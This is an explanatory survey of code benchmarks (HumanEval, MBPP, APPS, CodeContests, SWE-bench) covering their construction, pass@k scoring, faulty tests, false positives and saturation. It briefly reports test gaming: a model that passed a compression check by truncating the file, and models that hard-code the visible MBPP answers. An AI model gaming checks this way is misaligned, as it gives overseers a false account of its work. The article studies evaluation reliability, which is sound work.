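# Code Benchmarks with Written Specifications and Tests: Their Limits, the Cost of New Domains, and Evaluation without References

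## What HumanEval, MBPP, APPS and CodeContests contain and how they score a model

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems used to measure how well a language model writes programs. The model writes a program from a description of each problem, and the program is then run on inputs with known correct results. The model's score is the share of problems it solves. APPS, HumanEval and MBPP came out in 2021, and CodeContests in 2022. Many later papers on testing code models use these benchmarks, extend them or respond to their faults.

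The *specification* is the description the model receives, written in words and sometimes including worked examples. A *reference solution* is a program that the benchmark's makers accept as correct and use to check the tests. A *test case* is an input with its expected output or some other check on the result, and a program *passes* a task only if it passes every test case. The *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right. All four benchmarks use a set of tests as the oracle, though a reference solution or a person can also be one.

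### A HumanEval item from prompt to verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on Python code from GitHub. According to OpenAI's dataset page, each HumanEval item has five fields: an identifier, the prompt, a reference solution, a test function, and the name of the function that the tests call.

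HumanEval's item 31 requires a function that decides whether a number is prime. The prompt contains the function signature, `is_prime(n)`, and a docstring, which is explanatory text placed directly under the first line of a Python function. This docstring has one sentence and seven worked examples, which show, for example, that 101 is prime and 1 is not. The reference solution returns False for anything below 2, then tries possible divisors from 2 upwards and returns True if none divides the number. The test function runs a candidate program on 6, 101, 1 and several other numbers and asserts that each result is correct.

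The model receives only the prompt and continues it. Because a model can keep generating text after it finishes the function, Chen and colleagues stopped Codex when it began something new, such as another function definition or a print statement. The test harness then attaches the continuation to the prompt and runs the result against the test function. A program fails the item if it crashes or fails any assertion. Nobody reads these programs before they run, and some public code is malicious, so Chen and colleagues ran them in a sandbox. They used gVisor, which imitates the host computer's resources to keep programs away from the real ones, and added firewall rules to block network traffic.

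Chen and colleagues printed eight random Codex samples for this item, three of which were correct. Four of the five wrong ones don't handle numbers below 2, so they return True for 1, even though the docstring gives that case as an example. The fifth was a placeholder comment with no working code. The tests caught all five, and they run quickly. In a sample run shown with *human eval*, the harness that OpenAI published with the benchmark, testing 32,800 programs (200 for each item) took about 16 minutes.

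### Why tests replaced text matching

Before 2021 most researchers scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. They required an exact match or used a graded measure such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. On the prime-number item, BLEU would probably score one of the wrong samples above one of the right ones. The wrong sample repeats the reference solution's loop almost word for word and lacks only the check for numbers below 2. The right sample handles 2 and the even numbers separately, then tries odd divisors up to the square root in a single line.

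Chen and colleagues tested whether BLEU separates correct programs from incorrect ones. They scored all the HumanEval samples from the largest Codex model, which had 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), against the reference solutions. The scores of programs that passed the tests overlapped heavily with those of programs that failed, and wrong programs often scored above right ones. They plotted only four randomly chosen problems from one model, so the result shows that BLEU can mislead but not how often it does. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, tested other models on other problems and found that BLEU sometimes moved in the opposite direction to accuracy. BLEU is also flawed in principle, because many different programs compute the same function and a reference solution is only one of them.

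Chen and colleagues also pointed out that human developers judge code by unit tests, which are small automatic checks on one piece of a program. These tests save a lot of labour. When the team trained a model on the reverse task, writing docstrings for existing code, unit tests couldn't check the English text, so they graded it by hand. This took so long that they graded only ten docstrings per problem, 1,640 in all. However, passing unit tests shows only that a program works on the inputs tested.

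### Scoring repeated attempts: pass@k

A language model usually samples its output at random, so two attempts at the same prompt can give different programs. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% when at least one of 100 samples had to be correct. A reported score therefore needs to include the number of attempts allowed. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all of a task's tests, averaged over tasks.

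The direct way to estimate it is to draw k programs per task and note whether any passed. Chen and colleagues rejected this because the result varies too much from run to run. They drew a larger number n of samples for each task (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. Suppose a model produces 10 samples for a task, 3 of them correct, and k is 2. The 10 samples form 45 pairs, and the 7 wrong ones form 21, so the estimate for this task is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. If fewer than k samples failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

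Estimating pass@k directly from the model's observed success rate gives a result that is too low on average. If three of ten samples are correct, this shortcut puts the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds at 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. That amounts to drawing from the ten samples with replacement, so the same program can come up twice, and a repeat adds no new chance of success. The gap grows when k, the number of attempts, is large relative to n, the number of samples. With 200 samples, one of them correct, and k = 100, exactly half of all groups of 100 contain the correct program, so the formula gives 0.50, while the shortcut gives 0.39. Chen and colleagues found that the error persists even when n is more than five times k, and that it shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory could raise its score merely by sampling more.

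Their formula has no such bias. If p is the model's true chance of success on a task, the samples in any group of k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula averages over all such groups, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@100 applies to a user who has tests to pick out a correct program from 100 samples, but someone accepting an autocomplete suggestion has no tests. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on Codex-S, a Codex variant with additional training on standalone functions. It solved 77.5% of HumanEval when they used the tests to choose among 100 samples, and 44.5% when they submitted only the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, also depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

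As models improved, pass@1 became the commonly reported score. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, reports pass@1 from a single deterministic sample per problem. When n and k equal 1, the formula reduces to the fraction of problems solved.

### How each benchmark was made

OpenAI's engineers and researchers wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote new problems because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, where Chen and colleagues found more than ten public repositories of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. Old contest problems would have measured recall as well as skill. Publishing HumanEval on GitHub created the same risk, as OpenAI noted on the dataset's page. The problems cover language comprehension, simple mathematics and elementary algorithms, and some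 resemble easy questions from software job interviews.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) comes from the Google paper *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers from an internal pool, who had basic Python knowledge, wrote each problem as a short statement, a self-contained function that solves it, and three test cases. The instructions asked for statements concrete enough for a person to turn into code without asking questions, and allowed workers to use internet references. Most of the 974 problem statements are one sentence long, and the median reference solution is five lines. Austin and colleagues tagged 100 random problems and found that 58% were mathematical and 43% involved list processing (a problem could have several tags). Because some statements were vague or had odd tests, the researchers corrected and pruned a portion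 of the problems by hand to produce a verified subset of 426.

Unlike HumanEval, MBPP also includes all three of a problem's test cases in the prompt, written as Python assertions, with an instruction to satisfy them. A model could therefore pass by writing a program that only returns the three listed answers. Austin and colleagues checked for this with held-out tests and found that it happened only occasionally. Their scoring was generous in another way, because they sampled 80 programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any one of them was correct. Their best model without extra training solved 59.6% of problems by this measure.

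Unlike the two hand-written sets, APPS (Automated Programming Progress Standard) is a collection of existing problems. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 10,000 of them from open coding sites including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, with 131,777 test cases and 232,421 solutions by human programmers. They wrote a separate parser for each site, converted images of equations into text, removed problems that depended on figures, filtered out duplicates, and spent six months polishing the result. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing, and the test half averages 21.2 test cases per problem. Each problem has an introductory, interview or competition level, based on the difficulty ratings on the original sites.

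APPS problem statements average 293 words. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2024) compares prompt lengths in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and reports about 26 per problem for MBPP, 68 for HumanEval and more than 257 for APPS. Many APPS problems also require a complete program that reads input and prints output, while HumanEval and MBPP problems require a single function.

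Hendrycks and colleagues reported two scores on APPS: the average share of test cases passed, and the share of problems with every test passed, which they called strict accuracy. The two scores can differ widely. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, passed 14.7% of the test cases on introductory problems but solved 3.9% of the problems. Chen and colleagues used only strict accuracy when they ran Codex on APPS, and requiring every test to pass has since become the norm.

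CodeContests came out of DeepMind's work on AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions. Li, Choi and colleagues (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022) gathered problems, correct and incorrect human submissions, and visible tests from Codeforces, and added two older public collections to the training part. They split the data by date to keep test problems out of training. Everything in the training part was public by 14 July 2021, and the 165 test problems appeared after 21 September 2021.

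Codeforces does not display its longer test cases in full, which left the scraped problems poorly tested, so Li and colleagues generated more tests. They randomly altered existing inputs, for example by adding to or subtracting from integers or by swapping characters in strings. They then ran 30 correct human solutions on each altered input and kept it only if all 30 produced the same output, which became the expected answer. They stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. A problem in the test split has on average 1.7 example tests from its statement, 9.4 hidden tests from Codeforces and 192.7 generated ones. The method needs no human tester, but it needs many correct solutions, which are available from a contest site with hundreds of thousands of users but not for most other kinds of programming.

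CodeContests problems can be much harder than `is_prime`. In "Backspace", the program is given two strings and must decide whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. The statement doesn't suggest a method, so a solver has to see that comparing the strings from the end makes the problem easy. The program must also handle 200,000 characters within two seconds. Li and colleagues also scored attempts as in a contest. Their measure, n@k, lets a system generate k programs, then use the example tests to help choose n of them, usually 10, to submit to the hidden tests. If a system may submit every sample, n@k is the same as pass@k. AlphaCode's best version solved 34.2% of the held-out problems under n@k.

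| | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | new problems | new problems | coding sites | Codeforces; older collections in the training part |
| Size | 164 | 974, of which 426 verified by hand | 10,000, half for testing | 13,610, of which 165 for testing |
| Tests per problem | 7.7 | 3, all shown to the model | 21.2 in the test half | about 204 in the test part |
| Who wrote the specification | OpenAI staff | crowdworkers | the sites' problem authors | contest problem authors |
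| Skill tested | turning a docstring into a short function | basic Python from a one-sentence request | understanding a long statement and finding an algorithm | finding an algorithm that is also fast enough |

### How far scores have risen

These benchmarks let any laboratory automatically score programs by what they do, on the same problems as everyone else. Scores on HumanEval have risen quickly. In 2021, with one sample per problem, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, the open model GPT-J solved 11.4%, and Codex solved 28.8%. OpenAI's public table of scores, *simple evals*, lists versions of GPT-4 Turbo at 84% to 88%, GPT-4o at 90% to 91%, and GPT-4.1 at 94.5%. In 2025, o4-mini on its highest reasoning setting reached 99.3%, which leaves about one problem unsolved. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the table in July 2025.

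The rise is as striking among models close in size to Codex, which had 12 billion parameters. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports pass@1 scores of 76.5% and 80.2% for two openly available Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and no instruction training.

Scores on the other benchmarks are harder to compare. In 2024, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 70% of introductory, 36% of interview and 10% of competition problems in a sample of 300 that Fan and colleagues drew from APPS. GPT-Neo had earlier solved 3.9%, 0.6% and none. Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the researchers ran it in the same way. On MBPP, Fan and colleagues measured 85.7% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, while *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports about 56% to 59% for the much stronger GPT-5, depending on the prompt. The same paper reports 94.5%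 to 96.3% for GPT-5 on HumanEval. The most likely explanation for GPT-5's lower MBPP score is the set-up, because the two groups used different prompts and software, and MBPP circulates in an original and a corrected form.

HumanEval no longer separates high-scoring models well. Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a few problems can change a ranking. In OpenAI's table, o3 scores 87.4% and the smaller o4-mini 97.3%, although o3 is ahead on the same table's graduate-level science questions. In *Sharpen Without Search*, one training method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 2 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 5.6, so the increase could be due to chance.

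Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its observed ceiling and the differences between them fall within statistical noise. They name HumanEval as a case of rapid saturation. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. The most consistent predictors were age and a small number of test items, and HumanEval is five years old with 164 items. It is still heavily used. Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025), in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, surveyed research on how models reason about code and found that most evaluation still used a few popular code-generation benchmarks, which they think limits what the results can show about software engineering more broadly.

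## How tests and descriptions misjudge programs

Scores such as pass@1 count the programs that pass a benchmark's tests, but some of those programs are wrong. A *false positive* is a wrong program that the benchmark accepts, usually because none of its tests triggers the fault. A *false negative* is a correct program that the benchmark rejects, often because a test checks something the specification does not mention. False positives raise a model's score and false negatives lower it, so a benchmark with many errors of both kinds can still produce a plausible score.

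Benchmarks have good reason to hide most of their tests from the model, and a hidden test is fair if the specification covers what it checks. *Relic* (2026) gives an example involving file formats. If the specification requires a program to read any valid JSON file, any valid JSON file is a fair test, even one with a peculiar structure. If the specification asks for JSON and CSV but the tests also include YAML, the YAML tests are unfair because no solver could have known to support that format.

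### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval's item 58 asks for a function that returns the distinct elements two lists share, in sorted order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a wrong ChatGPT answer that passes HumanEval's tests. The function sorts the shared elements but then returns them as a Python set, which doesn't keep its elements in order. On many inputs the result is still sorted. Python places the whole numbers of a small set in eight slots, according to the remainder on division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4, the shared elements in one HumanEval test, happen to come back in order. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first, so the function returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

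That input came from EvalPlus, a tool that Liu and colleagues built to add test cases to existing benchmarks. For each problem, EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing test inputs, then prompts it for difficult new ones, which yields about 30. A language model is useful here because some inputs must satisfy a condition that random generation would rarely meet, such as being a palindrome. Querying it thousands of times would be slow and expensive, so a simple program generates the rest by repeatedly picking an input from the pool, making a small change that suits its data type, and adding the result to the pool. The program can raise or lower a number by 1, remove or repeat part of a string, or remove, repeat or add a list item. It can also change a list item according to that item's own type. For instance, it could turn [6, 8, 1] into [6, 9, 1] or [6, 8, 8, 1].

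Every new input also needs a correct answer, which EvalPlus takes from the reference solution. A candidate program fails if its output differs. This works only on inputs the problem is meant to cover, because two correct programs for positive numbers, for example, can behave differently on a negative one. For 83 of the 164 problems, Liu and colleagues wrote assertions (such as n > 0) by hand to define the valid inputs, and EvalPlus discarded inputs that violated them.

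The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per problem, about 80 times the original average of 9.6 that Liu and colleagues give. (HumanEval's makers gave 7.7. The higher count includes four problems that compare a program with the reference solution on many random inputs.) The same team later increased MBPP's average 35 times, from 3.1 tests to 108.5, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a copy of the project's release notes.

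Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on HumanEval+, and almost every score fell. The table gives four of them, with one deterministic sample per problem, and four MBPP scores from the EvalPlus leaderboard.

| Model | Benchmark | Original tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | HumanEval | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | HumanEval | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | HumanEval | 73.2% | 64.6% |
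| Phind-CodeLlama | HumanEval | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | MBPP | 83.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MBPP | 82.5% | 69.7% |
| WizardCoder-Python | MBPP | 73.2% | 59.9% |
| Gemini Pro | MBPP | 72.9% | 57.9% |

Liu and colleagues stressed that the ranking changed too, with two open models, WizardCoder and Phind, overtaking ChatGPT. WizardCoder leads by only two problems out of 164, which is little evidence that it is better. Phind's lead is more convincing. It lost 7 problems to the new tests while ChatGPT lost 16, which moved it from three problems behind to six ahead. The four models tested on MBPP kept their order.

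Among the models in this study, false positives made up about the same share of apparent solutions for stronger and weaker models, even though the stronger ones wrote fewer wrong programs. Of the HumanEval problems that GPT-4 appeared to solve, 14% were false positives. The figure was 15% for GPT-J, which appeared to solve about a seventh as many. The mistakes left in a stronger model's programs are probably subtler, so a handful of tests is less likely to catch them.

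### How often an accepted program is wrong

Li and colleagues measured false positives by hand in 2022, when they built CodeContests. For each benchmark, they randomly chose 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode had apparently solved and read one accepted program per problem. They also counted programs that gave correct answers but exceeded the time limit.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
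|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests before the added tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These figures are rough because each row covers only 50 programs. The 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44% for HumanEval and from about 1% to 13% for the final CodeContests, so the gain from the added tests is unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues drew a million samples per problem for CodeContests, 10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval. A model with more attempts has more chances to get a wrong program past the tests, so the comparison, if anything, puts CodeContests at a disadvantage.

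APPS has nearly three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, but twice the rate of wrong programs among those that pass. An average hides problems with very few tests, and several tests may check nearly the same case. Many contest problems also have only two possible answers, so a program that always prints YES can pass a short list of tests. Li and colleagues therefore dropped problems from the held-out splits unless they had at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs. They had less success with slow programs, which still made up 42% of the accepted ones. They generated new tests by slightly altering existing inputs, which probably rarely produces the very large inputs that expose a slow algorithm.

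Later contest benchmarks face the same shortage of tests. *VeriContest* (2026) reports that LeetCode and Codeforces still don't publish their hidden tests. It generated its own, an average of 246.4 per problem, which run 99.6% of the lines in the accepted programs. But tests can run nearly all of a program's code and still miss errors, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They cut HumanEval+ down to a small set of tests that still ran every branch the full set ran. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on the small set, compared with 88.4% on the original HumanEval tests and 76.2% on the full HumanEval+, so the small set missed many of the wrong programs that the full set caught.

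Choosing tests that had already caught wrong programs from other models worked much better. GPT-4 scored 78.7% on that selection, which had about 14 tests per problem. Combining this criterion with the others gave HumanEval+ Mini, which is 47 times smaller than the full set and has nearly the same effect on scores.

### Faulty descriptions and reference solutions

More tests don't help if the problem is unclear. One MBPP item asks for a function that counts the squares in a rectangle. A 4-by-3 grid has 12 unit squares, but it has 20 squares if the 2-by-2 and 3-by-3 ones count as well. A program that returns either number fits the description, but the tests can accept only one. A model could work out the intended reading from the three tests in the prompt, but then it is solving a different problem from the one described.

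Austin and colleagues found other oddities in their dataset. Some functions took unusual arguments. For instance, the tests for finding the smallest missing element in a sorted array pass two extra numbers that the description doesn't mention. Some reference solutions truncated decimal results to integers, and the tests compared the integers. For the verified subset, the team gave every function an ordinary signature, removed ambiguity, and made the tests match the descriptions.

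To measure the effect of the editing, they ran the same model on 100 problems that appear in both versions. It solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited ones. Part of the gain came from fixing unfair problems, and part probably came from making problems easier, since an ordinary function signature is easier to guess. The editing also missed some errors. MBPP+ started with 399 of the verified problems, but some reference solutions were wrong and had to be corrected, and another 21 broken tasks were later removed.

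HumanEval's reference solutions had errors as well. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared the outputs with the originals, which exposed 18 faulty ones, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. Item 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. Its reference solution rejects a date if

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

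The programmer wanted to reject day 31 in the four months with 30 days. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the line rejects day 31 in every month, including 31 December. No original HumanEval test contained a date that revealed the error.

An error like this matters more when a benchmark's tests are generated automatically. Most of HumanEval's expected answers were written by hand, so the faulty date function did no harm. EvalPlus takes its expected answers from the reference solution, and the old one would have caused every correct program to fail when given a 31 December date. That is why Liu and colleagues rewrote the solutions first. Corrections continued for years, and one later release fixed the test cases for four HumanEval+ problems, the input conditions for seven and the wording of one.

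### Tests that require unstated details in SWE-bench

HumanEval and MBPP problems are small enough for a careful reader to check one in minutes. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real software. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, a bug report or request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. The oracle has two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and must pass after the patch, and the other checks that existing behaviour still works. The project's developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

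To clean up the benchmark, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that it re-examined the 138 of those 500 that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests required one particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other flaws.

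Tests can require a particular implementation, as in a task from pylint, a code checker. The task is to make a diagram tool display Python type hints, but the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A solver who puts the same logic in a function with another name fails with an import error before any check runs. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' change fixed three separate issues, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

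OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 tasks, ones that o3 had trouble with, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Still, a model that solved every other task would score about 84%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training, stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

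Each task in Pro includes a list of requirements and interfaces in addition to the issue, but Pro's makers acknowledge that the tests can still reject valid solutions, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of Pro it had made five months earlier. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's two-stage review of all 731 public tasks. First, an automatic filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents with access to the code then examined the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers 249 (34.1%), which OpenAI summarises as about 30%. The defects were tests that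 were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that checked too little.

The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit doesn't measure how many defects the filter missed or how often the engineers would call an ordinary task broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. The two results are compatible because a task whose tests check too little counts as broken but is easy to pass.

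Scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. The model passed those because the tests were weak, it guessed what the developers had done, or it remembered the solution.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in every task of both benchmarks. They gave the specification and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks where the answer was already known from human reviews and agent results, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of all tasks in Verified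 and 35% in Pro. The rate for Pro is less certain because they had no Pro tasks known to be sound.

One flagged task comes from Django, a web framework. The task is to stop a date-entry widget from crashing when someone submits a very large year. The test requires the widget to return the exact string "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue description. For other kinds of invalid date, the widget already returns whatever the user typed. A fix that did the same here would stop the crash but fail the test.

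The 30 best submissions on the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged tests. They checked that the looser tests still rejected the unfixed code and accepted the developers' fix. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the strict tests, and 61% passed.

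Loosening tests lets more patches pass whether or not the original tests were unfair, so a control is needed. On the control tasks, which neither model had flagged, Claude changed no tests when it had the choice. When it was required to loosen one anyway, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them on five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of those patches and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches missed a related case that the original test had rightly covered.

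If all the newly passing patches counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank, by up to ten places. These gains are upper limits. Aggarwal and Hu inspected only a few of the patches, and the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges that had rated them too strict. Even a fraction of the gain would matter at the top of a leaderboard, where neighbouring submissions differ by only a few tasks.

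### Accepted patches that miss part of the task

SWE-bench's tests can also be too weak, as in another Django task. Django tables can have a default sort order, and the task is to stop the fields in that order from affecting how a query groups its rows. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a fault in queries where the programmer sets the order explicitly. The tests use only the default order, so they miss it.

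In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in 4,487 accepted patches from recent models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and three newer benchmarks designed to avoid weak tests. For each patch, an agent breaks the task description into separate requirements, looks for ones the patch may violate, and writes a test for each. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second agent then checks each remaining test against the description alone and discards any that the description doesn't support.

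One task in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, adds a feature to a small programming language so that a programmer can reverse a list `a` by writing `a[::-1] = a`. The accepted patch is faulty because it copies values one at a time into the same list that it reads from. With [1, 2, 3], it first writes 1 into the last position, so when it later reads that position to fill the first one, it gets 1 instead of 3, and the result is [1, 2, 1]. The official tests only assign from a separate list, where this bug doesn't occur. In another DeepSWE task, a test checks only that one compressed file is shorter than another, and a model passed it by cutting bytes off the end, which leaves a file that no program can decompress.

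Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 of the accepted patches, or 34.4%, which lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Every rejection comes with a test that anyone can rerun. The description must support each test, which is important because a patch can differ from the reference solution without being wrong. When earlier researchers compared patches directly with the developers' fix, they could confirm that only 28.6% of the differing patches they reviewed were incorrect. The 33.2% figure doesn't account for correct patches that the benchmark's tests rejected, because Yao and colleagues assume that the tests never require more than the description does. The audits of Verified and Pro contradict this assumption for a substantial share of tasks.

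Strengthening tests can also make them reject correct programs. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of server programs, used one agent to write harder tests and another to review them. The reviewer rejected 113 candidate tests, mostly because the first agent had read too much into the task or checked things its written requirements didn't support.

### What a score can tell when faulty items remain

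Suppose a model writes a right program for a share p of a benchmark's tasks. If the tests reject a share β of right programs and accept a share α of wrong ones, the expected score is

$$s = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

With β at 15% and α at 10%, a model that is right on 60% of tasks scores 55%, and one that is right on 70% scores 62.5%. The ten-point difference shrinks to 7.5, but the order stays the same. This assumes that both models suffer the two errors at the same rates, and the evidence is that they don't. ChatGPT lost more than twice as many problems as Phind-CodeLlama under the extended HumanEval tests, and looser SWE-bench tests would raise some submissions' scores nearly twice as much as others'. Such differences may change the order of two models that are two or three points apart, but usually not when the gap is large.

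The errors also don't fully offset each other. Aggarwal and Hu report that when the SWE-ABS study strengthened the Verified tests, the new tests rejected about 20% of the patches from the top 30 submissions that the old tests had accepted. Those submissions solve about 75% of tasks on average, so the stricter tests would lower their scores by about 15 points, and looser tests for the flagged tasks would add back at most 7 to 12. Researchers haven't applied both corrections together, so the true success rate of these agents on Verified remains unknown.

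Even accurate tests check only a program's behaviour. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written patches from mid-2024 to late 2025 that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on their ability. Still, a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified is a poor guide to the share of issues an agent could close unaided.

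## What it takes to write a benchmark for a new domain by hand

Even with perfect tests, HumanEval, MBPP, APPS and CodeContests would measure only a small part of programming. Their tasks are mostly short, self-contained and algorithmic, and usually call for Python. They leave out most *domains*, meaning kinds of programming work with their own libraries, language or conventions, such as data science, hardware design or instrument control. To test a model in one of these domains, someone has to write new tasks, and most of that work requires knowing the domain already.

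### What the four benchmarks leave out

Mathematics and list processing are the most common topics in MBPP. Among the problems that Austin and colleagues tagged, 19% involved strings and only 2% centred on other data structures. In *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) sorted the HumanEval problems by the skill they require. About 18% need only elementary operations such as arithmetic, and another 20% mainly test familiarity with Python and its packages. Models failed on these two groups much less often than on the rest.

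Programs for all four benchmarks work on plain values such as numbers, strings and lists, so a model never has to clean a table, draw a chart or move a motor. Tests on plain values also take little effort to write, because anyone can check an expected answer, such as that 101 is prime.

The range of benchmarks has widened since 2021, though less than their number suggests. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 earlier benchmarks, eight of which cover a single language, usually Python. It also tests models on 2,324 functions from real projects in five languages. GPT-5.4 without help wrote 48.8% of them correctly, although older models already solve almost all of HumanEval. A tool that finds related code in the project and adds it to the prompt raised the figure to 71.7%, so much of the difficulty lies in knowing the surrounding code, which HumanEval doesn't test.

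### Translating old problems into new languages

The easiest way to write a benchmark for a new domain is to reuse problems that already have tests. *CodeGeeX* (2023) built HumanEval-X by rewriting the prompt, reference solution and tests of all 164 HumanEval problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, which made 656 new versions. Much of the care went into small differences between languages. Python's `round` rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so 8.5 becomes 8, while the other languages round it to 9. *CodeGeeX* changed the expected answers to match each language.

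Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, automated the translation of HumanEval and MBPP by writing 18 small compilers, one for each target language. The compilers convert each problem's function signature, description, type annotations and tests. They don't need to translate function bodies, because the model being tested writes those. The compilers total about 2,400 lines of code and range from 38 lines for Racket to 479 for Swift.

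When translating HumanEval into other languages, Cassano and colleagues dropped three problems that include Python helper functions. Up to five more could not be translated into certain languages that lack equivalents for the types those problems use. The researchers left out C and SQL because those languages lack natural counterparts to Python's data types.

Other faults appeared only when Swift programmers looked at the results. *SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova) found eight HumanEval problems in MultiPL-E's Swift version that no model had solved. One used `operator`, a reserved word in Swift, as an argument label. Another still expected Python's rounding, the difference that HumanEval-X had corrected by hand. In the MBPP part, about 10% of the problems had serious faults involving tuples. One asked for a function that turns an array of any length into a tuple, which is impossible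 in Swift because its tuples have a fixed size.

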